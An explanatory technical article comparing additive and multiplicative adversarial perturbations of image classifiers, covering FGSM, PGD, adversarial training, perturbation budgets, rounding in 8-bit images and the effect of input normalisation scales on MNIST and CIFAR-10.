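# Multiplicative and additive adversarial perturbations of images

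## Background: pixel values, gradients and two ways to perturb an image

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually a small one, chosen to make an image classifier mislabel the image. Most research concerns additive perturbations, which add a separately chosen amount to each pixel value. A multiplicative perturbation instead multiplies each pixel value by its own factor. Researchers use both kinds to look for a classifier's errors, and train classifiers on the perturbed images to try to reduce those errors.

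### Pixel values and two datasets

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel. Most image files store each number in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue. Programmers usually start by dividing the stored values by 255, so that black is 0 and white is 1. This 0-to-1 scale is the raw pixel scale, and x denotes a value on it.

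Some papers use a 0-to-255 scale and others a 0-to-1 scale, so a limit of 8 in one paper is the same as a limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, in another. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, report everything on the 0-to-1 scale, where switching a greyscale pixel from fully on to fully off changes its value by 1.0 rather than 255.

Research on adversarial perturbations often uses two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, white on black, each 28 × 28 pixels (784 values). The images have few intermediate greys. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe them as essentially binary, with each pixel roughly recording "ink" or "no ink". CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values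 per pixel (3,072 values). Each dataset includes 10,000 test images.

### The loss and its gradient

The classifiers here are neural networks that take in the pixel values and return a probability for each class. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability. The loss is a single number that measures how bad the output is, given the correct label y. It is usually the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. At p = 0.9 the loss is 0.105, and at p = 0.1 it is 2.303. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, in many small steps, each meant to lower the average loss.

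To find those adjustments, a program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Continuing the same calculation back one more stage gives the gradient with respect to the pixels, written g. Each entry of g corresponds to one pixel value and is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises.

Take three grey pixels, x = (0, 0.5, 0.8), and suppose that g = (2, −0.5, 0.1). Raising the first pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. Raising the second by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.005, and the third hardly matters. For a small change δ to all of them at once,

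L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + g₃δ₃.

This linear approximation is accurate only near x, but most attacks start from it. In *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch software library, Inkawhich (2018) describes the attack as the reverse of training, because the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase the loss.

### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

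Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image x and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change r that made the network assign that label to x + r, while keeping every value of x + r between 0 and 1. They found such a change for every image they tried, and it was usually hard to see. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On MNIST, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

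Most later work fixes the maximum size of the perturbation in advance. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) defines an adversarial example as an input x + δ that the classifier gets wrong, where the size of δ is at most ε, the budget. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a label chosen beforehand.

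"Size" has three common meanings. The table shows the size, in each sense, of two changes to the three grey pixels. The two changes differ only in whether they alter the third pixel.

| Measure | Definition | δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0) | δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any one value | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.05 | 0.064 |
| ℓ0 | number of pixels changed | 2 | 3 |

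An ℓ∞ budget thus lets every pixel value change at once, each by up to ε. On CIFAR-10, changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that is common for the same dataset. Budgets in different measures are therefore hard to compare. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three is a perfect measure of how similar two images look to a person.

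A sensible ε also depends on the images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST, nearly ten times the 8/255 it used on CIFAR-10. MNIST digits are essentially black and white, so they stay legible under changes that would spoil a photograph. Even for digits, a budget above 0.5 is too large, because an attacker can then turn any image into a uniform grey that gives a classifier no information about the original.

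### From one step to many

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the linear approximation has an easy maximum. Each pixel should move by the full ε, upwards where its gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues. With ε = 0.04, the three example pixels become (0.04, 0.46, 0.84), and the predicted rise in loss is 0.04 × (2 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.104. The change (0.03, −0.04, 0) has the same ℓ∞ size, but its predicted rise is only 0.08. FGSM uses only the signs of the entries in g, so the third pixel moves as far as the first even though its gradient is one twentieth as large.

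The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the gradient's magnitudes. That sum grows with the number of pixels, while the largest change to any pixel stays at ε. Goodfellow and colleagues took this to be the main reason why adversarial examples exist. If the gradient's average magnitude on an MNIST image is 0.05, the predicted rise over 784 pixels at ε = 0.1 is 3.92, which would take the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to about 0.02. Real networks are not linear, but they appear to be close enough to linear for the attack to work. At ε = 0.25, one of the MNIST networks that Goodfellow and colleagues tested misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The MNIST network in Inkawhich's tutorial classifies 98.7% of test images correctly with no attack, 90.6% at ε = 0.1, 55.8% at 0.2 and 16.5% at 0.3.

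The weakness of FGSM is that g changes as the image moves, so a direction that is best at the start may be poor further out. The remedy in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) is to take many small steps, recompute the gradient at each, and clip the result after every step so that it stays within ε of the original. In the now usual notation,

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(gᵗ)),

where gᵗ is the gradient at the current image, α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest value inside it. With α = 0.03 and ε = 0.04, two upward steps would take the first example pixel from 0 to 0.03 and then to 0.06, and the projection puts it back at 0.04. The method goes by the name projected gradient descent, or PGD, although it climbs the loss. (It descends on the negative of the loss.)

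Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from a random starting point within the budget, with 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and 7 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. To check whether PGD was stopping at poor local maxima, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in clearly different places, but the final losses were nearly the same. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better. They acknowledge that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist.

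### Adversarial training

If PGD can find bad perturbations, a network can train on them. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as one problem inside another:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ within the budget ].

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the perturbation that gives the highest loss under the current weights. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on x + δ instead of x. For each batch, the program runs a few steps of PGD on every image, then updates the weights using the perturbed images. The update treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst-case perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neither condition holds for these networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

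The effectiveness of adversarial training depends on the strength of the inner attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a network on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM images, which cut its error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more. But Mądry and colleagues found that, at large ε, networks trained on FGSM images overfitted to those perturbations and had no resistance to PGD. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) reports a related instability in small MNIST networks, where FGSM training disturbed accuracy even on clean images.

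Mądry and colleagues used PGD as the inner attack in adversarial training. Their MNIST network had 89.3% accuracy under their strongest attack. CIFAR-10 was much harder, and the network trained on it had 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. On clean images it had 87.3% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for a network with ordinary training.

Adversarial training is still the standard method among defences without a proof of robustness, and its results on CIFAR-10 have improved a good deal. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 budget. The most robust model correctly classifies 75.28% of images under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, and 93.6% of clean images. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on clean images, about six points higher. None of these figures is a guarantee. Jung and Szyller distinguish such defences, which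 researchers can only test by attacking them, from certified ones, which come with a proof that no perturbation within a stated size changes the model's answer.

### Multiplying instead of adding

All the attacks described so far add something to the image. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, calls additive perturbations the simplest and most common kind, but the min-max problem does not require addition. Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, write the perturbed image as a general function of the original and parameters that the attacker controls. Such functions include addition, blurring and covering part of the image.

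A multiplicative perturbation uses the function

x′ = m · x,

with a separate factor m for each pixel value. A factor of 1 leaves the value as it was, 1.2 makes it a fifth brighter and 0.8 a fifth darker. The budget is a limit r on how far any factor may be from 1. With r = 0.2 and factors (1.2, 0.8, 1.2), the three example pixels go from (0, 0.5, 0.8) to (0, 0.4, 0.96). The first stays where it was because zero times anything is zero, which matters a great deal for images that are mostly black, such as MNIST digits.

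Multiplying a pixel value x by m is the same as adding (m − 1) · x to it, so the amount added depends on the pixel's brightness. Lo and Patel (2020) call this a signal-dependent additive perturbation in *MultAV*. They based their attack on video classifiers on it, and took the idea from speckle, a multiplicative noise common in radar and ultrasound images.

A mask is the special case in which every factor is between 0 and 1, inclusive. On the raw pixel scale, a factor of 0 turns a pixel black and a factor of 1 leaves it unchanged, so a mask can hide parts of an image but cannot brighten any. In *Learning with Multiplicative Perturbations*, Yang and Ji (2019) trained classifiers with masks chosen to change the network's output as much as possible. They aimed to improve accuracy, particularly when few images have labels, and did not propose the masks as an attack.

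Most networks use input normalisation, a fixed rescaling of the pixel values before the first layer. The usual formula is u = (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the dataset's pixel values (0.1307 and 0.3081 for MNIST in the tutorial by Inkawhich). Training tends to be faster and steadier when the inputs centre on zero and have a similar spread in every colour channel. Normalisation also changes which pixel value is represented by zero, and therefore which value multiplication leaves unchanged.

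## Choosing the form: which pixels each can change, and by how much

An additive budget sets the same limit on how much each pixel can change, while a multiplicative budget on the raw pixel scale lets bright pixels change more than dark ones. Multiplying x by m is the same as adding δ = (m − 1)x, so a limit of r on |m − 1| is a limit of r · x on |δ|. A multiplicative perturbation is therefore an additive one with a separate limit for each pixel, proportional to that pixel's value.

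### A limit that follows brightness

Suppose r = 0.04 and ε = 0.02. The additive budget allows any pixel to change by up to 0.02. The multiplicative budget allows a white pixel (x = 1) to change by up to 0.04, a mid-grey pixel (x = 0.5) by up to 0.02, and a dark pixel (x = 0.1) by up to 0.004. A black pixel cannot change at all under the multiplicative budget, because its value on this scale is 0 and multiplication leaves 0 unchanged. The two budgets allow the same change at x = ε/r, which here is 0.5. The multiplicative budget allows larger changes than the additive one for brighter pixels and smaller changes for darker ones.

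No raw value exceeds 1, so r · x never exceeds r. If r is no larger than ε, every image within the multiplicative budget is also within the additive one, and the best multiplicative perturbation cannot raise the loss more than the best additive perturbation. An image within the additive budget may still fall outside the multiplicative one, because darker pixels need larger factors for the same change. Changing a white pixel by 0.02 takes a factor of only 0.98 or 1.02, but raising a pixel at 0.1 by 0.02 takes a factor of 1.2, and raising one at 0.01 takes a factor of 3. No factor can change a black pixel, because its value is 0.

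In *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning*, Altinses and Schwung (2026) make the same substitution in a study of faulty sensors, but describe the multiplicative model as more general because dividing δ by x turns any additive change into a relative one. They restrict this step to nonzero x, which excludes black pixels, so the additive form is more general for images that contain them. Most of an MNIST digit is black, for example, so most additive changes to it have no multiplicative equivalent.

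The same paper calculates that, in a network layer with random, independent weights that average zero, the expected squared change in the outputs is proportional to the sum of δ² for an additive perturbation and to the sum of ((m − 1)x)² for a multiplicative one. A 10% change to a pixel at 0.2 therefore has one sixteenth of the expected effect of a 10% change to a pixel at 0.8. This result describes a layer before training. A trained network can be far more sensitive to some pixels than to others, and the sensitive pixels may include dark ones.

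### Erasing strokes and drawing them

In handwriting images, a multiplicative mask cannot add strokes to the black background, because black pixels stay black whatever the factor. An 8 looks much like a 3 with two extra strokes on the left that close its loops. A mask with factors of 0 on those two strokes turns the 8 into something like a 3, but no mask can add the strokes needed to turn the 3 into an 8.

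Factors larger than 1 can brighten a grey pixel, but they cannot change a black one, because its value is zero. Yang and Ji worried that masks, which can only darken an image, might be a poor choice when the contrast is already low. They suggested doubling the mask, so that the factors run from 0 to 2, though they found that ordinary masks worked reasonably well on all their datasets.

However, a network may need much less than a person does to recognize an 8. Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Adversarial Ink*, designed attacks on MNIST classifiers in which each pixel's change is a multiple of its value, so the black background stays black. Their main network had one hidden layer of 100 units and classified 97% of test images correctly. They compared an additive attack, which could alter any pixel, with an "ink-only" attack, which could alter only pixels that were not black. Both attacks minimized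 the ℓ2 size of the change, and the ink-only attack had no cap on the multiples, so the two effectively differed only in which pixels they could alter.

For 1,000 images, Beerens and Higham recorded which wrong label took the smallest change. Some of the results, as shares of the images of each original digit:

| Original digit and easiest wrong label | Any pixel | Ink only | What a person would expect to need |
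|---|---|---|---|
| 9 → 4 | 23% | 63% | removing the top of the loop |
| 4 → 9 | 64% | 36% | adding a stroke |
| 3 → 7 | 4% | 10% | removing strokes |
| 3 → 8 | 15% | 12% | adding strokes |
| 8 → 3 | 40% | 28% | removing strokes |
| 5 → 8 | 13% | 26% | adding strokes |

The first three rows fit the idea that a multiplicative attack favours labels it can reach by removing ink, but the last three do not fit it well. 8 was still the easiest wrong label for 12% of the 3s, although the attack could not draw any of the missing strokes. The share of 5s for which 8 was easiest doubled, and the share of 8s for which 3 was easiest fell. Blocked pixels limit what a person could be led to see in the image, but they are a poor predictor of the network's mistakes.

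Blocking changes to the background makes an attack harder. Across 900 targeted attacks, on 100 images with nine wrong labels each, the additive attack generally succeeded with smaller changes than the ink-only attack. This is expected, because the ink-only attack searches a subset of the same changes. But the ink-only images looked more natural, as they could have been drawn with a blotchy pen, while the additive attack left smudges on the background.

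Beerens and Higham also tried minimising the largest relative change to any pixel, the quantity that r limits. The resulting images had large, obviously faded areas. Once one pixel has to change by, say, 30%, changing every other pixel by 30% too doesn't increase this measure.

### The largest first-order rise in loss

The linear approximation gives a more exact comparison. Under an additive budget, FGSM achieves the largest predicted rise:

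largest additive rise ≈ ε · Σ|gᵢ|.

For a multiplicative perturbation, δᵢ is (mᵢ − 1)xᵢ, so the predicted rise is the sum of (mᵢ − 1)xᵢgᵢ. Each term is largest when mᵢ is 1 + r for a positive gradient and 1 − r for a negative one, so

largest multiplicative rise ≈ r · Σ|xᵢgᵢ|.

The multiplicative formula differs from the additive one only in weighting each entry of the gradient by the pixel value. Both follow from a lemma that Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) prove in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. By this lemma, the largest first-order rise in the loss is the budget times the "dual norm" of the gradient, which for an ℓ∞ budget is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. In the multiplicative case the attacker chooses m, so the lemma applies to the gradient of the loss with respect to m, which is the elementwise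 product x · g.

Take three pixels, x = (0, 0.4, 1), with g = (5, 1, −0.5), ε = 0.02 and r = 0.04.

| | Black pixel | Grey pixel | White pixel | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value x | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | |
| Gradient g | 5 | 1 | −0.5 | |
| Additive change | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.02 | |
| Predicted rise | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Multiplicative change | 0 | +0.016 | −0.04 | |
| Predicted rise | 0 | 0.016 | 0.02 | 0.036 |

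The additive perturbation gives a predicted rise more than three times as large as the multiplicative one, even though r is twice ε. The additive rise is larger because of the black pixel, which contributes 0.10 of the 0.13. Without that pixel, the additive rise would be 0.03, slightly less than the multiplicative rise of 0.036. To reach 0.13, the multiplicative perturbation would need an r of about 0.14, which would darken the white pixel by 14%.

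Dividing one formula by the other shows that the ratio of the multiplicative rise to the additive rise is r/ε times the average pixel value, weighted by the size of each pixel's gradient. In the example that average is about 0.14, because most of the gradient falls on the black pixel. A real digit could easily have a similar average. The mean pixel value in MNIST is 0.1307, so if gradient size were unrelated to brightness, r would have to be about 7.7 times ε for the two rises to match. An additive budget of 0.1 would then correspond to r = 0.77, which lets a stroke lose more than three quarters of its brightness.

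The linear approximation is doubtful for changes that large. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that the lemma is exact only for infinitesimal changes and that higher-order effects could dominate for larger ones, although the first-order term appeared to matter most in their own additive experiments. Mądry and colleagues found some adversarial perturbations that pointed against the gradient at the original image, a direction in which the linear approximation predicts that the loss will fall.

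Beerens and Higham checked the multiplicative form more directly. For each of 1,000 images, they calculated a first-order bound on how far a given relative change could move the network's outputs. Like the formula above, the bound weights each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. If it were a good guide, images with higher bounds would need smaller changes. The correlation between the bound and the size of the successful change was −0.33 for one multiplicative attack and −0.34 for the other, compared with −0.52 for the additive equivalent. Beerens and Higham suggest that the approximation was less accurate for the multiplicative attacks because their changes were larger. The first-order rise therefore only roughly indicates which images are vulnerable, and it seems less reliable for multiplicative perturbations.

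### Ratios and logarithms

Limiting |m − 1| has an awkward feature. Brightening a pixel by a factor of 1.25 and then darkening it by a factor of 0.8 restores the original, yet the first step needs r = 0.25 and the second only r = 0.2. Lo and Patel avoid this with a ratio bound, a limit on how many times larger or smaller a pixel value may become:

max(x′/x, x/x′) ≤ ρ.

With ρ = 1.04, the factor can range from 1/1.04 (about 0.962) to 1.04. This is almost the same as r = 0.04, which allows factors from 0.96 to 1.04. The two limits differ more for large changes. A ratio bound of 2 allows factors from 0.5 to 2, whereas r = 1 allows factors from 0 to 2 and so lets an attacker turn any pixel black. No finite ratio bound allows a factor of 0 on a pixel that is not already black, because x/x′ grows without limit as x′ approaches zero.

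The formula also fails when x = 0. A black pixel that stays black gives 0/0, so a program that computes the ratio directly will produce an undefined value. Writing the limit as x/ρ ≤ x′ ≤ ρx avoids dividing by a pixel value. This form is equivalent for positive values, and for a black pixel it correctly allows only x′ = 0.

Taking logarithms turns the product back into a sum:

log x′ = log x + log m.

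On a logarithmic scale, a multiplicative perturbation is additive, and a ratio bound of ρ is an ℓ∞ budget of log ρ. Sign-based attacks such as FGSM and PGD therefore carry over with little change, and Lo and Patel's attack on video classifiers is in effect a version of PGD on this scale. The scale excludes black pixels because the logarithm of zero is undefined, and it spaces very dark pixel values far apart. Going from a stored value of 1 to 2 takes almost 18 times the budget that a ratio bound of 1.04 allows, while going from 250 to 255 takes about half of it.

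There is a perceptual argument for measuring changes this way. *GreedyFool* (2020), a paper on making perturbations hard to see, appeals to the Weber–Fechner law from psychophysics. Weber's part of the law holds that the smallest noticeable change in a stimulus is a constant proportion of its intensity. Fechner treated each just-noticeable change as one equal step in sensation, and adding up the steps gives a perceived intensity of

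S = k ln I + C,

where I is the physical intensity and k and C are constants. If this held for pixel values, a 4% change would be about equally visible at any brightness, while a change of ε would stand out more in dark areas than in bright ones.

The visibility of a change depends on more than brightness, though. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) also treats a uniform ε as suboptimal for human vision, but replaces it with a map of the smallest visible difference at each pixel. The map accounts for the brightness of the surrounding area and for local contrast, because people notice changes more easily on flat areas than on textured ones. It also treats the colour channels differently, because the eye is more sensitive to shifts in red and green than in blue. A ratio bound allows some of the largest changes in the picture in a clear sky, because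 the sky is bright, but they may be easy to see there because it is also flat.

### Small changes in stored images

A ratio bound of 1.04 and an additive budget of 4/255, or four stored levels, are similar in strength only for pixels of a certain brightness, though Lo and Patel use both and treat them as similar. The table shows the range allowed for four stored pixel values. The last column rounds to the nearest whole level, as a program must when saving the result in an 8-bit file.

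| Stored value | ±4 levels | Ratio bound of 1.04 | Ratio bound, after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 to 14 | 9.6 to 10.4 | 10 |
| 100 | 96 to 104 | 96.2 to 104 | 96 to 104 |
| 250 | 246 to 254 | 240.4 to 260 | 240 to 255 |

The ratio bound and the additive bound of four levels match at a pixel value of about 100. At 250, the ratio bound lets the pixel darken by ten levels instead of four, or brighten to the top of the scale. At 10, it allows less than half a level in either direction, so rounding removes the change.

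A multiplicative perturbation cannot change black pixels, and rounding prevents it from changing nearly black ones too. A 4% increase reaches half a level only when the stored value is at least 12.5, so pixels below about 13 cannot change in a saved image. Those from 13 to 37 can brighten by only one level. Rounding can also push a change slightly past the limit of 1.04, since going from 100 to 96 is a ratio of 1.042.

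None of this applies if the program passes the perturbed values to the network without saving them first, because even a change of a tenth of a level then affects the output. By Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples, a network may respond to such tiny changes because many of them can add up. They also argue that a classifier should ignore changes smaller than the precision of its input, since an 8-bit image discards anything below 1/255 of the full range. An attack on unrounded values can thus use dark pixels whose changes would be lost to rounding in a saved file.

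### How many images each form can reach

Yang and Ji claim that the solution space of multiplicative perturbations, meaning the set of perturbed images that the method can produce, is "much larger" than that of additive ones. This seems to contradict all of the above. Their evidence is a diagram in which additive examples lie only on the surface of a ball or box of radius ε around the image, while masked examples can fall anywhere inside a rectangle.

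The diagram compares the output of one additive algorithm with everything that a mask could produce. One-step attacks land on the surface because they always use the whole budget, but the budget, including the one in Yang and Ji's own equations, allows any perturbation of size ε or less. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) treats the fixed step as a weakness of FGSM because it leaves much of the permitted region unexplored, and notes that random starts and repeated steps, as in PGD, explore more of it.

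Stronger attacks use smaller changes as well as the largest ones. In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,000 successful adversarial examples that AutoAttack had produced with ε = 4/255. On CIFAR-10, 70.43% of the changes to individual values were at the limit of ±ε, compared with 42.23% on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs. An image is on the surface of the ℓ∞ box if any of its values has changed by the full ε, so most of these examples are probably still on the surface. But they are not at the corners of the box, where FGSM puts an image by changing every value by exactly ε.

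A fairer comparison counts the possible results for each attack. Yang and Ji define their masks as binary, with every factor 0 or 1, so an image with n values above zero has 2ⁿ possible results. FGSM moves each value up or down by ε, which also gives 2ⁿ possible results when no value is at the edge of the range. The counts are equal if the image has no black pixels. If it has some, the additive attack has more possible results, because it can still raise those pixels or leave them alone.

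When both forms can use intermediate values, the number of levels a pixel can take depends on the budget. A pixel with a stored value of 100 can take 101 levels under a mask, from 0 to 100, but only 9 under an additive budget of 4/255. For bright images, this difference supports Yang and Ji's claim, but it arises because the mask can reduce the pixel to 0, while the additive budget can change it by at most 4 levels. A pixel at 10 also has 9 levels under that additive budget. Under a ratio bound of 1.04, after rounding, the pixel at 100 still has 9 levels, but the pixel at 10 has only one. An additive budget of 255 levels would allow every possible image.

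Yang and Ji also point to an experiment on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The network they trained on masks had more widely spread weights than the one they trained on additive perturbations. They attribute this to the greater variety of the masks. But the masks were also much more visible than the additive perturbations, so the wider spread may come from perturbing the images more strongly rather than from multiplying.

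### What speaks for each form

*A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (Machiraju and Balasubramanian, 2020) studies how fog affects networks that steer cars, and proposes that a perturbed image should count as a fair test if a person would still give the same answer. By that standard, the choice between multiplicative and additive perturbations depends on which changes the classifier should withstand.

The main argument for the additive form is that it can alter every pixel, including the black background of a digit, where a network may be very sensitive, and that it also covers small multiplicative changes. If a classifier gives the right answer for every additive perturbation up to 8/255, it does so for every set of factors within 3.1% of 1, provided that the factors apply to raw pixel values. A tester learns something new from trying multiplicative perturbations on such a classifier only when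 r is larger than that. The additive form also suits noise that does not depend on the signal, such as interference during transmission, and it makes results easier to compare. Nan and colleagues observe, for instance, that purification defences, which try to remove a perturbation before classifying the image, have been tested mainly against additive perturbations.

The multiplicative form is the better choice when the error grows with the signal. Altinses and Schwung give the examples of fluctuating sensor gain, fading in communication channels and calibration errors in imaging. The budget also needs no conversion between pixel scales, because a 4% change is the same on a 0-to-1 scale as on a 0-to-255 scale.

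The other good reason to multiply is to keep a background clean, as in Beerens and Higham's ink attacks. Their results suggest that robustness to one form may not bring robustness to the other, so testing only with additive perturbations could be misleading here. In their test on just 100 images, a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, was harder to attack than their simpler networks when any pixel could change. When only the ink could change, it was no harder to attack on most images and did better only on the most resistant ones.

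Whether multiplication mainly alters the writing or the background depends on which the file stores with higher pixel values. MNIST has white writing on black, so multiplication alters the writing. An ordinary scan has dark ink on white paper, so multiplying its raw values would alter the paper most and leave fully black ink unchanged. To alter the ink this way, an attacker would have to invert the image first.

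The limit can also be set separately for each pixel, which avoids choosing between the two forms. Beerens and Higham write it as |δᵢ| ≤ εfᵢ, where fᵢ is the tolerance for pixel i. Setting every fᵢ to 1 gives the usual additive limit, and setting fᵢ = xᵢ gives the multiplicative one. Someone who only wants to protect the background of a photograph can set the tolerance to 0 there and to 1 everywhere else, which lets even the black parts of the main object change.

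## Choosing the input scale: which pixel value multiplication leaves unchanged

Multiplication leaves zero unchanged. Zero is black on the raw pixel scale, but on other common input scales it is mid-grey, white or the average brightness of a dataset. The same factors can therefore change different pixels, depending on whether a program multiplies the raw or the normalised values.

### The rule for shift and scale

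Normalisation turns a raw value x into u = (x − μ)/σ. To see what multiplying u by m does to the image, convert the result back to the raw pixel scale by multiplying by σ and adding μ:

x′ = μ + σ · m · (x − μ)/σ = μ + m(x − μ).

Multiplying a standardized pixel value (x − μ)/σ by m and converting back to the original scale gives μ + m(x − μ), because σ cancels. A pixel at x = μ therefore stays unchanged for any m. For other pixels, m multiplies the distance from μ, so factors between 0 and 1 bring them closer to μ and factors above 1 push them further away.

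For an additive perturbation, the same conversion gives

x′ = μ + σ(u + δ) = x + σδ.

When the perturbation is additive, μ cancels but σ remains. For instance, adding 0.1 to a standardised MNIST value adds 0.031 to the raw value, because σ is 0.3081. This is why *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of classifiers for financial images, converts its additive budget when the network takes standardised inputs.

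So the shift matters only for multiplying and the scale only for adding. The table applies the rule to several input scales.

| Input scale | μ | σ | Fixed value | Adding 0.1 to u changes x by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | black | 0.1 |
| 0 to 255 | 0 | 1/255 | black | 0.0004 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | mid-grey | 0.1 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | mid-grey | 0.05 |
| −1 to 0 | 1 | 1 | white | 0.1 |
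| Standardised MNIST | 0.1307 | 0.3081 | dark grey | 0.031 |

Multiplying pixel values by the same factors changes an image in the same way on the −0.5 to 0.5 scale as on the −1 to 1 scale, because both scales have mid-grey at zero.

Two people can easily use different scales without noticing. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) surveys the normalisation in common software and finds that two tools may use different scales for the same network and dataset. A single tool may also use different scales for different networks, as Keras, a popular library, does for two standard ImageNet networks. If someone runs a multiplicative attack with r = 0.04 in two tools that use different scales, the results may differ only because multiplication leaves a different pixel value unchanged in each.

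For colour images, standardisation usually uses a separate μ for each channel, so the value that multiplication leaves unchanged is a colour. The ImageNet averages are 125, 122 and 114 on the 0-to-255 scale, a slightly warm grey. A pure red pixel has raw values of (1, 0, 0), so multiplying them can darken the red but cannot add green or blue, whereas multiplying the standardised values can change all three channels.

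### Why Yang and Ji centred MNIST

Yang and Ji subtracted 0.5 from every raw MNIST pixel value, so their network took inputs from −0.5 to 0.5. They did this so that masks could change the black background, whose pixels now had the value −0.5 instead of 0.

"Valid" here means that the mask can change the pixel. Elsewhere in this literature, a valid image is usually one whose values are all in range. On the 0-to-1 scale, a black pixel stays at 0 under any mask, so it is always in range but never valid in the sense used here.

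Some evidence suggests that the background of MNIST images matters to an attacker. Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*, observed that additive attacks often changed background pixels, and that the classifier gave the right label once they removed those changes. When they rounded every pixel to black or white before classification, the accuracy of an ordinary MNIST network under attack rose from 0% to 74.64%. Rounding also repairs the strokes, so the background may not account for the whole improvement.

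Centring moves the value at which pixels are blocked from black, the most common value in MNIST, to mid-grey, which is rare. Eykholt and colleagues found that about 82% of MNIST pixels are close to black, 8% are close to white, and the other 10% are spread fairly evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. No pixel in an 8-bit file is exactly at this new value, because 0.5 corresponds to a stored value of 127.5, which is not a whole number.

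Pixels near mid-grey still hardly change. With r = 0.04, a pixel must be at least 12.5 levels from 127.5 for its change to reach half a level, so rounding removes any change to stored values from 116 to 139. If the intermediate greys are evenly spread, only about 1% of MNIST pixels fall in this range. On the raw pixel scale, the same r cannot change stored values below about 13, which include most of the 82% of pixels that are close to black.

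### What a mask does on each scale

A factor of 0 moves every pixel to the fixed value. The table shows the effect of such a mask on a black, a mid-grey and a white pixel on three scales. Each cell gives the normalised value u before masking and the resulting change in the raw value.

| Original pixel | 0 to 1: all become 0 | −0.5 to 0.5: all become 0.5 | Standardised MNIST: all become 0.1307 |
|---|---|---|---|
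| Black (x = 0) | u = 0, no change | u = −0.5, change +0.5 | u = −0.424, change +0.131 |
| Mid-grey (x = 0.5) | u = 0.5, change −0.5 | u = 0, no change | u = 1.199, change −0.369 |
| White (x = 1) | u = 1, change −1 | u = 0.5, change −0.5 | u = 2.821, change −0.869 |

A factor of 0.5 halves each pixel's distance from the value that multiplication leaves unchanged. That value is black on the raw pixel scale, so a mask darkens pixels towards black. It is mid-grey on the centred scale, so a mask makes bright pixels darker and dark pixels brighter. Applying one factor to the whole image then turns down its contrast about mid-grey, and a factor of 0 makes it a uniform grey. The unchanged value for standardised MNIST is a dark grey, so a mask can nearly blacken a stroke but can also lighten the background, by up to 13% of the full range.

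The input scale changes what a mask can do to a digit. On the centred scale, the mask that turned an 8 into something like a 3 only fades the two left-hand strokes to mid-grey, so they are still visible against the black background. To hide them, the mask must also cover the background around them, which leaves a grey patch. However, a mask on this scale can also add the missing left-hand strokes to a 3, though only in mid-grey.

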